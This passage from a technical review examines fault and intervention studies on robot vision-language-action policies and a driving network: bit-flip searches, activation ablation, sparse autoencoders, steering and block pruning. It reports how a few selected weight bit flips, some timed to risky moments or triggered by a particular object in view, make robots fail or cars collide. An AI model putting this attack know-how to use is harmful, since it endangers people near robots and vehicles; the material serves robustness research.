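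The pattern also appeared in SimplerEnv, another simulator, with a different robot and a version of OpenVLA that had no LIBERO training. On a task that required moving one object near another, the success rate over 24 trials fell from 58.3% to 12.5% with three selected flips and to zero with ten. With 300 random flips, it was 41.7%. On a second task, picking up a can, three selected flips reduced the success rate to zero, but this is weaker evidence because the rate was only 20.8% without flips.

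Storing weights in four bits instead of eight didn't remove the sensitivity. OpenVLA fell from 76.7% to 46.7% with one selected flip and to zero with two, and $\pi_0$ still needed about 100 flips. If INT4 and INT8 cover the same range of weights, one INT4 step is about 18 times as large, and flipping the top bit changes the weight by slightly more than it does in INT8. The factor $(4^B-1)/3$ in the formula from Bacellar and colleagues falls from 21,845 to 85, but this doesn't imply a large improvement, because the factor counts integer steps, which are larger in INT4.

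### Floating-point weights are different

In a floating-point network, a random bit flip can be almost as bad as a selected one, because in bfloat16 an average of one in 16 random flips hits the top exponent bit. The resulting huge errors dominate the average error, even though Bacellar and colleagues exclude infinite and undefined values from it.

This explains why ten or more random flips in OpenVLA-OFT's bfloat16 weights produced undefined numbers, while 300 in its INT8 weights had almost no effect. Ten random flips have a 48% chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit, and 68 have a 99% chance, so ten isn't a sharp threshold. In a control experiment in *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 68 random flips reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98% to zero. *FlipVLA* mainly shows that selected flips can make a policy fail only when a particular object is in view, so a normal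 success rate doesn't rule out harmful errors.

Large language models show the same contrast between bit types. Galil and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, on 50 mathematics problems. It solved 78% of them with no bits flipped, 70% after 27 random sign flips, and 6% after a single random exponent flip.

### Where the harmful bits are

In the two OpenVLA policies, most of the highest-ranked bits are in an early block of the language model, labeled block 1 (the second of 32 if numbering starts at zero). In OpenVLA-OFT, the small action head also ranks high. In $\pi_0$, the highest-ranked bits are concentrated in the last layer of the action expert rather than in the vision-language backbone.

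The finding for the early block is consistent with results for image classifiers, where an error near the input passes through every later layer and can grow. An error in the last layer of the action expert, at the opposite end of the network, reaches the action almost directly and recurs at each of the ten refinement steps. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment tests them.

The most sensitive layer in $\pi_0$ also depends on how the search defines harm. For most push directions, 81 to 92 of the 100 selected flips were in the last expert layer, but for one random direction, 44 were in the first layer and 43 in the last. When the search targeted larger actions in any direction, the flips were often concentrated in a layer between the first and last. These results suggest that the action expert has a small group of sensitive layers rather than a single weak one.

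For OpenVLA-OFT, the search covered 228 weight matrices in the language model and the action head. It left out the vision encoders, so the ranking doesn't show whether they are more sensitive than block 1. The shielding test gives some confirmation that block 1 matters, since protecting it alone preserved most of OpenVLA's successes.

### Why flow-matching policies took more flips

It took about 100 to 300 bit flips to make the flow-matching policies fail, and one to five for the others. The open-loop results make it doubtful that the main reason is the refinement steps removing part of the error, as they do with disturbances in the starting noise. Three selected flips disturbed the actions of both $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA by similar shares of their normal size, yet OpenVLA failed every trial and $\pi_0$ still succeeded in some trials with ten times as many flips. Much of the difference between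 these two policies must arise after the action leaves the network, or from which parts of the action are wrong. Refinement also doesn't explain why $\pi_{0.5}$ withstood more flips than $\pi_0$, even though each flip was estimated to do more damage to it.

Part of the gap between $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA may come from the search method. When the researchers looked for flips that enlarged $\pi_0$'s actions in any direction, they needed about 1,000 to bring its success rate to zero. They needed only about 100 when they looked for flips that all pushed the actions the same way. A third search, which started from a zero gradient, left the success rate at 76.7% even after 1,000 flips, so that search alone could have made $\pi_0$ look nearly immune. A better search could lower $\pi_0$'s count again, but OpenVLA's count is already one to five and could not fall much.

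The researchers also tested whether errors from different refinement steps cancel each other, using a coherence measure that is 1 if the error pushes the action the same way at every step and 0 if the pushes cancel completely. Over ten repeated searches, coherence averaged 1.000 for flips that pushed in one direction and 0.969 for the less effective kind. The difference was fairly consistent in sign, but its 95% interval, −0.019 to 0.081, includes zero. Cancelling about 3% of the error can hardly explain a tenfold difference in the number of flips, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

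The policies also differ in their backbones. The two OpenVLA policies are built on Llama 2, and the two flow-matching policies on the smaller PaliGemma. A fairer test would use policies with different heads on the same backbone, like those Kim and colleagues built to compare regression, token and diffusion heads on OpenVLA. Until someone runs the same search on such policies, the gap between these four models can't be credited to flow matching itself.

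### The real-arm test

For the block-in-bowl test on a real arm, the researchers took a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on real data and wrote the values that 100 INT8 flips would have produced into its weights:

| Condition | Successes in 20 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 100 random flips | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 100 selected flips | 0 | 0% to 17% |

The collapse is far too large to be due to chance. In simulation, 100 selected bit flips left a different $\pi_{0.5}$ with 9 successes in 30 trials, so the policy on the real robot was, if anything, more fragile. The results cover one task, and the researchers did not produce the errors by disturbing physical memory. They do not claim that real hardware faults could cause 100 to 300 flips at chosen places.

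All but one of the selected flips were in the layer that outputs the action, where a changed weight can affect every movement. Abbas and Seraj saw this kind of side effect in the same layer of their own $\pi_{0.5}$. They changed the layer by the smallest amount that should have stopped the robot from dropping a cube too early. Instead, the robot closed its gripper at the start of 94% of trials, before reaching anything, and successes fell from 5 in 64 to none.

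This may explain why the selected flips were so effective on the real arm, but the control can't confirm it because the random flips matched the selected ones only in number.

The evidence that random flips are harmless is also weaker than the evidence that selected flips are harmful. When Abbas and Seraj repeated trials with unchanged weights and the same random seeds, about a third of the outcomes changed. They calculate that comparing 32 pairs of trials can reliably detect only differences of at least about 27 percentage points, and that 64 pairs lower this threshold to about 19. Outcomes could vary more on their tasks than on tasks where a policy nearly always succeeds. Even so, 30 trials can't show whether $\pi_0$'s drop from 87% to 70% with 100 random flips was noise or a real loss.

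### Choosing the moment as well as the place

In the experiments on VLA models, the damaged weights stay in place for the whole trial. Zhao and colleagues, who studied the Supercombo driving network, looked for two bits whose flips most distorted the network's predicted path for the car, and also for the most dangerous moment to trigger the error. They chose the moment by applying safety rules to the driving situation. For example, they triggered an acceleration error when the car was already close to the one ahead and gaining on it.

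They ran the full method 400 times in the CARLA simulator, across four traffic situations and five kinds of driving error:

| Place of the two flips | Moment | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random weights | Risky | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice from 20 important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% |
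| Random choice from 20 important weights | Risky | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Selected bits | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Selected bits | Risky | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The choice of which bits to flip affected the collision rate far more than the choice of when to flip them. Selecting the bits raised the rate from zero to 80.5%. Choosing the moment as well added only five percentage points, which could be due to chance with a few hundred runs. But it made the danger appear sooner, after an average of 3.6 seconds instead of 6.5, which would leave a driver less time to react.

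The experiment probably understates the importance of timing. The "random" moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and approaching the one ahead. The errors also stayed in the weights until the run ended, so an early error could still cause a crash later. Timing matters more for a brief fault, such as the 30-frame throttle errors in the DriveFI experiments, because it may end before anything dangerous happens.

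Zhao and colleagues ranked the 20 important weights by gradient times weight value, which estimates how much each one contributes to an accurate path. By comparison, errors in random pairs of these weights rarely caused an accident. A weight can matter for general accuracy even if an error in it doesn't push the car towards another vehicle or out of its lane.

The type of bit may also explain part of the difference. All the comparison runs flipped sign bits, while the selected flips were in both exponent and sign bits. This version of Supercombo uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which an exponent flip can change a weight far more than a sign flip. Random exponent flips would have been a fairer control, and they might have caused accidents too.

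Steering errors were the most destructive. Errors that steered the car left took it out of its lane in 85% of runs, and errors that steered it right did so in 100%, within about two seconds on average. Errors that affected only acceleration led to a collision with the car ahead in 43.75% of runs.

The researchers repeated part of the test on a newer version of openpilot, with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. They used two of the four traffic situations and searched only for acceleration errors. Flipping two selected bits at risky moments caused a collision with the car ahead in 27.5% of runs, while flipping random pairs of bits from the 50 most important weights caused none.

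## Silencing, replacing and steering activations

To learn what a layer does, researchers disturb its activations while the policy runs and observe how the robot's movement changes. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers remove or silence brain tissue to find out its function. Bit-flip searches can show how little damage is enough to stop a robot, but they reveal little about the damaged layer's function.

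Some hardware faults have effects similar to silencing. The simplest way to silence a neuron is to set its output to zero, and about half the corrupted values in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues were zeros. But a fault rarely zeroes a whole layer for a whole run, so the silencing experiments are better evidence of what a layer contributes than of how often a robot would fail.

### Five ways to disturb a layer

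Let $h$ be the vector of activations at one layer and $h_i$ one of its numbers. The common operations are:

| Operation | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | $h_i \leftarrow 0$ |
| Clamping to the mean | $h_i \leftarrow \bar h_i$, the average over normal operation |
| Adding noise | $h \leftarrow h + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and $\sigma$ sets its size |
| Swapping | $h^{B} \leftarrow h^{A}$, where $A$ and $B$ are two different runs |
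| Scaling a feature | $h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_f\,d_f$ |

In the last row, the feature is a direction $d_f$ in the space of activations, and $z_f$ measures how strongly it is present. A coefficient $\alpha$ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, a value above 1 amplifies it, and a negative value reverses it.

Each operation can create activations that never occur in normal use. The robot may then fail because the later layers receive abnormal inputs, even if they didn't need the information the experimenter removed.

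Zeroing carries the greatest risk of pushing an activation far outside its normal range. Suppose a neuron's activation always stays close to 5 and varies by about 0.1 depending on whether the gripper holds something. Setting it to 0 removes the information about the gripper, but also shifts the activation by 50 times its normal variation. Clamping it to 5 removes the same information without the large shift.

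A neuron's mean activation can be an unnatural value too. If a neuron is near 1 while the gripper is open and near −1 while it is closed, its mean may be near 0, a value it takes only for an instant. Clamping one of two neurons that normally rise and fall together also produces combinations of values that never occur without the clamp.

Noise can also make a layer look more robust than it is. The action expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ represents each position with 1,024 numbers, and in that space a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03, with any given direction. If the policy reacts strongly to only one direction, about 3% of the noise's length typically lies along it.

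A swapped activation is more natural than a zero because it comes from a real run. But the rest of the network is still processing a different scene, so the combination may be new. Scaling is safe only near $\alpha = 1$, and it can't switch on an absent feature because any multiple of zero is zero.

The closed loop adds a further problem because once a disturbed policy has moved the arm into an unusual position, its activations would be unusual even if the experimenter stopped interfering. The network also cannot adapt to the disturbance, unlike one that engineers retrain after permanently removing some of its blocks.

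### Ablation in small control networks

In an early silencing experiment, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a network that controls a robot as it guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained the network five times from scratch by reinforcement learning. Three convolutional layers process the image, and fully connected layers turn the result into a forward movement, a sideways movement and a rotation. The researchers divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of neighbouring neurons, zeroed one group at a time, and recorded how the sideways movement and the rotation changed on 24 images.

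Ablating a group pushed the output in the same direction whatever the image showed, but the effect was large for only a few groups. A clustering algorithm sorted the 50 groups from the five networks into six types, each found in at least four of the networks. Lillian and colleagues conclude that the network has localized functions, such as moving right, much as a brain does.

The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. Ignoring the output's own activation function, zeroing a group $G$ just before the output changes action component $i$ by

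$$\delta a_i = -\sum_{j \in G} w_{ij}\,\bar h_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in G} w_{ij}\,(h_j - \bar h_j).$$

The first sum is the same for every image, which matches the constant shift the researchers saw. Any group with a non-zero average contribution would produce such a shift, whether or not it helps the robot decide when to turn. Clamping to the mean would have removed the shift and shown any remaining effect. The six types are only loosely separated, with a silhouette score of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the experiment compared outputs on stored images, it doesn't show whether a damaged network could still follow a wire.

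Two of the same researchers went on to measure performance. *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) trained agents for three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up and then balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. The networks had two fully connected layers, of 400 and 300 neurons, and no convolutional layers, so their inputs were almost certainly quantities such as positions and angles rather than images. These were therefore not visuomotor policies.

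The main test zeroed 30% of a layer's neurons at a time, in a window that moved along the layer in steps of ten neurons. The researchers report 29 ablations per layer, although only 22 such windows fit in the second layer. In the first layer, most ablations harmed both swing-up tasks but none affected balancing. In the second layer, nearly all harmed the two tasks with a cart, but many had little effect on the pendulum task.

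Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer holds the skill of swinging up and the second the skill of controlling the cart. However, each task had its own separately trained network, so this compares the first layers of three different networks. The swing-up tasks also take the agent through a wider range of positions and speeds than balancing does, so their first layers may simply have had less spare capacity.

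Some ablations raised the return, the total reward that the agent collects. The researchers suggest that certain neurons compete and that removing one side helps. The gains also suggest that training had not produced the best possible policy, since no ablation could improve one. The comparison appears to use one episode per ablation, so the smaller gains may be due to luck.

On average, zeroing a larger share of neurons lowered the return more, but their location also mattered. On the cart swing-up task, zeroing 20 particular neurons in the first layer made the agent fail, while zeroing most other groups of that size left the return close to normal.

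The most elaborate of these early experiments used a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head, and sensors for its own posture. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a single network on four tasks, including touching an orb twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network had a "core" module followed by policy layers that produced the movement, and both carried memory from one moment to the next.

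The researchers silenced neurons by clamping them to their mean activity between the two touches. Silencing 64 of the 128 neurons in the final policy layer disrupted the rat's spinning jump. Silencing core neurons left the jump intact but sometimes made the rat miss the orb.

Overwriting a layer with its average activity during a spin sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture. This worked more reliably in layers near the motor output. In the core, it mostly produced sporadic dashes.

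Together these results are stronger evidence than silencing alone, since manipulating the same layers could both disrupt and produce a movement. But part of the difference between the core and the policy layers was built in by design. The designers trained the core only to predict future reward, and gave the policy layers sensory input that bypassed it. With the core silenced, the policy layers still received input about the orb and the body, so a mild effect doesn't show that the core's information was unimportant. Merel and colleagues ran these tests on two trained networks.

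### Zeroing layers in VLA models

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, applied these methods to five VLA models in more than 420,000 robot trials, nearly all simulated. The models were $\pi_{0.5}$, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. The last three generate actions by flow matching or diffusion.

Zeroing any single layer of X-VLA reduced its LIBERO success rate to zero, and so did zeroing any layer of GR00T's action generator on the three suites tested. SmolVLA's average success rate across the four suites fell only from 67% to about 57%.

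The three models didn't receive the same treatment, so this result doesn't show that SmolVLA is more robust. In X-VLA and GR00T, Grant and colleagues zeroed the whole vector that runs from block to block, which erases everything the earlier blocks had computed. SmolVLA's code didn't allow this, so they zeroed only what one MLP adds to that vector. They note the difference and treat the X-VLA and GR00T results as upper limits on a layer's importance.

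Erasing the running vector at a layer would ruin a policy even if that layer contributed nothing, because the vector carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Zeroing only a block's contribution more closely resembles a fault in that block or its removal.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so silencing it can disturb all of them at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each activation vector as a combination of a few. In the version that Grant and colleagues used,

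$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top} z + b.$$

The matrix $W$ has four or eight times as many features as $h$ has entries, and $b$ is a learned offset. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The researchers then label a feature by comparing tasks that involve a concept, such as "open" or "bowl", with tasks that don't.

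To remove a feature, they set its value in $z$ to zero and add only the resulting change, $W^{\top}(z_{\text{new}} - z)$, to the original activation. This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Feeding the policy the reconstruction itself is a harsher test. These are the results for both, averaged over the layers tested or pooled across them:

| Model | Success, undisturbed | Reconstruction error | Success with reconstruction | Feature removals with no effect |
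|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 7.2% | 80.1% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 0.8% | 50.6% | 82% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 89.9% | 1.8% | 81.3% | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 1.0% | 80.0% | 59% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 0.2% | 67.2% | 28% |

The size of the reconstruction error doesn't predict how much performance drops. X-VLA's performance fell by about 45 percentage points with an error of 0.8% of the variance, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell by about 15 with an error nine times as large.

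The original OpenVLA did worst, never succeeding when the autoencoder replaced any layer except the last. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 4% to 13%, a range that includes the error OpenVLA-OFT tolerated. Grant and colleagues attribute the failures to OpenVLA's discrete action tokens, because a small error can change one token to another. The two policies share the Llama 2 backbone, so this is a fairer comparison of action heads than most, although OpenVLA-OFT also differs in its fine-tuning.

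Removing single features often had no effect, which Grant and colleagues interpret as a sign that several features represent each concept. The differences between models are hard to interpret. SmolVLA has the lowest share of harmless removals, but it also fails a third of its trials without any intervention, so its success rate would often change between two small batches by chance. The data also include only 140 feature–task combinations for SmolVLA, compared with 2,520 for $\pi_{0.5}$.

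Severe losses are harder to attribute to chance. At most layers of the $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert and GR00T's action generator, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. In the other three models, fewer than 10% of removals had this effect at almost every layer.

The effect also depended on when features were removed. In GR00T, removing them throughout the trial lowered success by 30.5 points, and removing them only in the early part lowered it by 29.7. Removing them only in the middle or only in the late part lowered it by about 14 points. Early removal may do more harm because a robot that starts off in the wrong direction may never get back to the object.

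A feature's label is weak evidence of whether the policy uses that feature. On LIBERO-Object, removing features of $\pi_{0.5}$ chosen for their link to a concept left success at 93%, while removing features chosen for their link to the arm's movements lowered success by 14 percentage points.

### Swapping in activations from another run

Swaps can test whether a layer carries a particular piece of information. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used them to study why policies fail when someone rewords an instruction. They ran each policy with the standard wording and with a paraphrase, keeping the images, the robot's state and any starting noise the same. Then they copied the instruction-related activations at one layer from the standard run into the paraphrase run. The recovery rate is

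$$R = 1 - \frac{d(\text{swapped},\ \text{standard})}{d(\text{paraphrase},\ \text{standard})},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between the predicted actions. A rate of 1 means that the swap restores the standard action completely.

In VLA-Adapter, a small model with a separate 24-block action policy, swapping activations at the last block alone recovered 96.8% of the difference and raised the success rate with paraphrases from 60% to 96%. Swapping in activations from an unrelated task shifted the action towards that task, so the block responds to what the activations contain. The best single layer recovered only 10.5% in SmolVLA and 31.3% in $\pi_{0.5}$.

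Task information therefore passes through one narrow point in VLA-Adapter but seems to enter at many layers in SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the swaps replaced different things. In VLA-Adapter, they replaced seven instruction-related positions at the entrance to a block. In the other two models, they replaced the instruction's keys and values (the numbers that attention reads) at one layer, so the action expert could still read the paraphrase at all the other layers.

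An error at VLA-Adapter's last block could send the robot after the wrong object, with nothing downstream to correct it, whereas a similar error at one layer of $\pi_{0.5}$ would compete with correct information from the other layers.

*From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) swapped activations between different camera observations instead of different wordings. Its policy, NEO-VLA, has no separately trained vision encoder. A light convolutional layer feeds the image into a 40-layer backbone, and a flow-matching action expert can read from any of the backbone's layers. Swaps in early layers raised the prediction error substantially more than swaps in later layers.

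The researchers conclude that the information needed for action appears in early layers, where fine spatial detail is still easy to reach. They also found that action experts that could read early layers of a frozen backbone did better than those limited to late layers, which supports this conclusion. The swap alone would be weaker evidence, because replacing an activation in an early layer can alter every later layer. The swap result also concerns predicted actions rather than completed tasks.

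### Direction and size

Swaps and random noise can change an activation by the same amount, so comparing them separates the effect of a disturbance's size from that of its direction. Yin and Zhang made a similar comparison in VLA-Adapter. From eight tasks, they estimated 32 directions that distinguish a paraphrase from the standard wording, then removed them from the activations in two other tasks. This reduced the gap between the actions produced by the two wordings from 0.436 to 0.228, while removing 32 random directions, matched in size, left it at 0.439.

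In closed loop, removing the wording directions raised the success rate with paraphrases from 55% to 90%. With 20 episodes, the exact 95% intervals are 32% to 77% and 68% to 99%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The action gap is the stronger result because the directions came from tasks outside the test.

Grant and colleagues ran a more drastic version in $\pi_{0.5}$. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and used them to replace the activations in its last two layers while the robot faced a different task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials, the robot's actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current task. Random vectors of the same length steered the robot towards the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 trials, which is no better than chance.

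However, the random vectors also reduced success from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object. A large enough disturbance in almost any direction near the output can stop a task, but making the robot do something else requires a particular direction.

Distance from normal activity doesn't explain the result either. Grant and colleagues found that the recorded activations were an average of 46.9 from normal, measured in units of the normal spread, against 18.0 for ordinary samples. But the random vectors were at least as far away and didn't produce the recorded task. When the researchers counted the recorded tasks as normal too, the averages moved closer together, to 32.9 and 20.0. Monitors that look for abnormal activations in a running robot also depend on what is counted as normal.

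### What a replayed activation can prove

Grant and colleagues read the 99.6% as evidence that $\pi_{0.5}$ stores a movement tied to fixed workspace coordinates rather than a concept of the task. They repeated the test on a real UR10e arm. With the recorded activations, the arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without them, it did so in none of 49 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still reached for that position in all 50 trials.

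Another possible explanation is that the swap simply made the policy replay recorded actions. The swap overwrote the output of the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every action position, and little remains after those layers except the step that turns features into movement. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the starting noise from the recorded run. If the recording fixes both the noise and the final features, the policy will repeat the recorded movement and miss an object that has moved, even if the intact network had used the object's position to work out that movement.

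The policy still completed 30% of the LIBERO-Goal trials when random vectors overwrote the last two layers, which doesn't fit this explanation well. If the overwriting had cut off the scene completely, almost no trials should have succeeded. The scene may have kept some influence, perhaps because the overwriting missed some of the refinement steps. Making the same swap in an early layer of the expert, with all the later layers free to respond to the scene, would be a much better test of whether the movement is tied to coordinates.

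The comparison between models has a similar weakness. SmolVLA followed the recorded task in only 52.1% of trials, which Grant and colleagues attribute to the way it interleaves its vision-language model and action expert. But the swap in SmolVLA again changed only what each MLP adds, and this weaker intervention could also explain the low rate.

### Steering in closed loop

Steering is meant to change a working policy's behavior without breaking the policy. Grant and colleagues describe earlier work by Häon and others, who changed the speed and lifting height of robots by clamping neurons in OpenVLA and a variant of $\pi_0$.

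Experiments that scaled features show that the safe range can be narrow. With a coefficient of −3, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell by 84 percentage points and that of OpenVLA-OFT by only 6. SmolVLA lost 3 points at a coefficient of 5, a change of the same size relative to the feature's normal value. GR00T lost 68 points at a coefficient of 9, but that change is twice as large, so the result isn't directly comparable.

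Adding a direction worked better than scaling one. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words, so that the policy no longer knew which of several possible tasks to do. They then added to the vision-language part of the network the average difference between its activations with the real instruction and with the filler. For $\pi_{0.5}$ this was a single direction $u$, scaled to a fraction $\rho$ of each activation's length:

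$$h \leftarrow h + \rho\,\lVert h\rVert\,u.$$

The other models received a separate difference for each position in the sequence. These are the successes on the chosen task:

| Condition | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler only | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and added difference | 113/150 | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
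| Filler and random addition | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |

In four of the five models, the edit restored much or all of the lost performance. This result is far more convincing than the replay experiment because the edit happens early (at layer 2 of the backbone in $\pi_{0.5}$) and specifies only the goal, so the rest of the network still has to locate the object and compute the movement.

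The method computes each edit from runs of the same task in the same scene, so it restores something the policy could already do. The experiments didn't test whether an edit could override a real instruction, which would be closer to what happens when a fault corrupts a working robot. The method made almost no difference in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and words in a single stack of layers.

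### From damage to function

Removing a layer can stop the robot from grasping even if that layer doesn't perform the grasp. Erasing any one of X-VLA's 24 layers stopped every task, and they can't all be the layer that performs the grasp.

In VLA-Adapter, correcting the activations at the last block nearly eliminated the problem with paraphrases. To test whether the fault lay in that block, Yin and Zhang retrained parts of the model with a more stable encoding of the instruction. Success on paraphrases was 34% when they trained only the last block, 49% when they trained the last four, and 75% when they trained the whole action policy. The information is easiest to correct at the last block, but the model's ability to use it also depends on the earlier blocks.

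If disturbing a layer has no effect, the layer may still matter. Grant and colleagues first tried to steer $\pi_{0.5}$ at backbone layers 9 and 13 and saw no effect, but the same kind of edit worked at layers 2 and 5. In SmolVLA, steering all positions in the same direction failed at every strength tested, while separate edits for each position succeeded about half the time.

A policy doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from one of its layers. Grant and colleagues found 20 of the 1,024 numbers in the last layer of the $\pi_{0.5}$ expert that were especially useful for identifying the current task. When they replaced those 20 with values from another task, success was 100% in three of the task pairs they report and 67% in a fourth. They take this as evidence that the goal and the movement are stored separately. But replacing 15 numbers linked to the arm's movement had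 just as little effect, so a simpler reading is that the policy doesn't depend on either small set at that layer.

A stronger case requires both removing a signal and adding it. In the virtual rodent, silencing the final policy layer disrupted a spinning jump, and overwriting its activity could trigger a spin. Adding the goal direction in $\pi_{0.5}$ supplies the missing goal. The matching test would subtract that direction while the real instruction is present. If the direction carries only the goal, the arm should still move smoothly and grasp well, but no longer favour the object that the instruction names.

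## Removing blocks and lowering numerical precision

Engineers deliberately alter the inside of a policy's network when they compress it to fit on a robot's own computer. Removing transformer blocks makes a large change in a few places, while quantization makes a small change to nearly every weight. Both are useful experiments because the engineer knows exactly what changed and can retrain the network afterwards. A VLA model can lose half the blocks in its language backbone and still do its tasks if it is retrained, but losing a quarter of them without retraining can make it fail most of the time.

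### Taking out whole blocks

Each block only adds a contribution $F_i$ to the running vector $h$, so removing block $i$ leaves $h_i = h_{i-1}$. The next block still receives a vector of the right length and in roughly the format it was trained on.

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, removed blocks from VLA models and then fine-tuned what was left. In one condition they removed every second block of a component, and in another they kept only its first and last blocks. These are the average success rates on LIBERO after fine-tuning:

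| Policy | Reduced part | Half kept | Two blocks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (95.0% intact) | Vision | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| | Language | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| | Action | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ (91.7% intact) | Vision | 80.8% | 62.4% |
| | Language | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| | Action | 93.2% | 26.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT's action head has no long stack of blocks, so the researchers narrowed its layers instead, from 4,096 units to 2,048 or 256. The language backbone holds most of the weights, so removing half its blocks shrank OpenVLA-OFT by 44.5%, compared with 3.6% for removing half the vision blocks.

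Sun and colleagues conclude that the language backbone is highly redundant for these tasks and that the vision and action parts tolerate much less. For the action part, the difference depends on how much they removed. With only two blocks left in its action expert, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in about three-quarters of trials, but with half of the expert's blocks left, it did as well as with half of its language blocks left.

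The vision result for OpenVLA-OFT is also less clear than the averages suggest. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy scored 92.4% with two blocks left in each vision encoder but only 77.2% with half of the blocks left. Only the two-block version kept the last DINOv2 block, so which blocks were removed may have mattered more than how many. In $\pi_{0.5}$, both versions kept the last vision block, and success fell steadily as more blocks were removed.

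The safer conclusion from the rise from 95.0% to 98.3% is that removing half the language blocks caused no measurable loss in performance on this benchmark. The rise doesn't show that a smaller backbone is better, because Sun and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and results can vary from one run to the next. The intact model may also have needed more training, since it scored below the 97.1% that Kim and colleagues reached with their own training recipe. Two other VLA models gave similar results: GigaBrain-0 stayed at 88.0%, and Lingbot-VLA went from 82.8% to 83.7%.

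Removing a language block from $\pi_{0.5}$ leaves part of it in place. The action expert reads keys and values from every backbone layer, so the researchers kept the weights that compute them, about a quarter of each block. Fine-tuning could then adapt these weights to their new role. The two-block version therefore had two complete blocks and the key and value weights from sixteen others.

Removing only part of each block can be worse than removing all of it. When Sun and colleagues removed only the attention layers from half of OpenVLA-OFT's language blocks, success after fine-tuning was 91.9%, compared with 65.6% when they removed only the MLPs. The reason may be that the remaining half of a block keeps adding output that makes little sense without the other half, but no experiment tests this. In $\pi_{0.5}$, success was between 93.3% and 94.1% whether they removed the attention layers,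 the MLPs or whole blocks.

### A score for choosing blocks

To decide which blocks to remove, Sun and colleagues propose a score called GateProbe. It starts from an imaginary gate $\alpha$ on the block's contribution:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + \alpha F_i(h_{i-1}).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the block works normally, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is gone. A small change in $\alpha$ moves $h_i$ along $F_i$, so by the chain rule the loss $L$ changes at the rate

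$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{i,k}}\,F_{i,k}.$$

This is the dot product of the downstream gradient and the block's contribution. The score is the average absolute value of this dot product over a set of training examples. Scoring all the blocks requires one forward and one backward pass per batch, and took about 25 seconds for $\pi_{0.5}$ on one data-centre GPU.

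Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the gradient at both of two blocks is (0.1, −2). Block A adds (3, 0) and block B adds (0.2, 0.5):

$$\text{A: } 0.1 \times 3 + (-2) \times 0 = 0.3$$

$$\text{B: } 0.1 \times 0.2 + (-2) \times 0.5 = -0.98$$

Block A moves the vector more than five times as far as block B, but B scores over three times as high because the loss is much more sensitive to the second number. GateProbe would therefore remove A, while a rule that removes the block with the smallest contribution would remove B.

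Removing a block takes $\alpha$ from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the loss is the negative of the sum. Removing B should raise the loss by 0.98, while removing A should lower it by 0.3. The score discards the sign, so a harmful block counts as useful. The sign is discarded because, in a well-trained network, the positive and negative values from different examples nearly cancel, and a signed average would be close to zero for every block.

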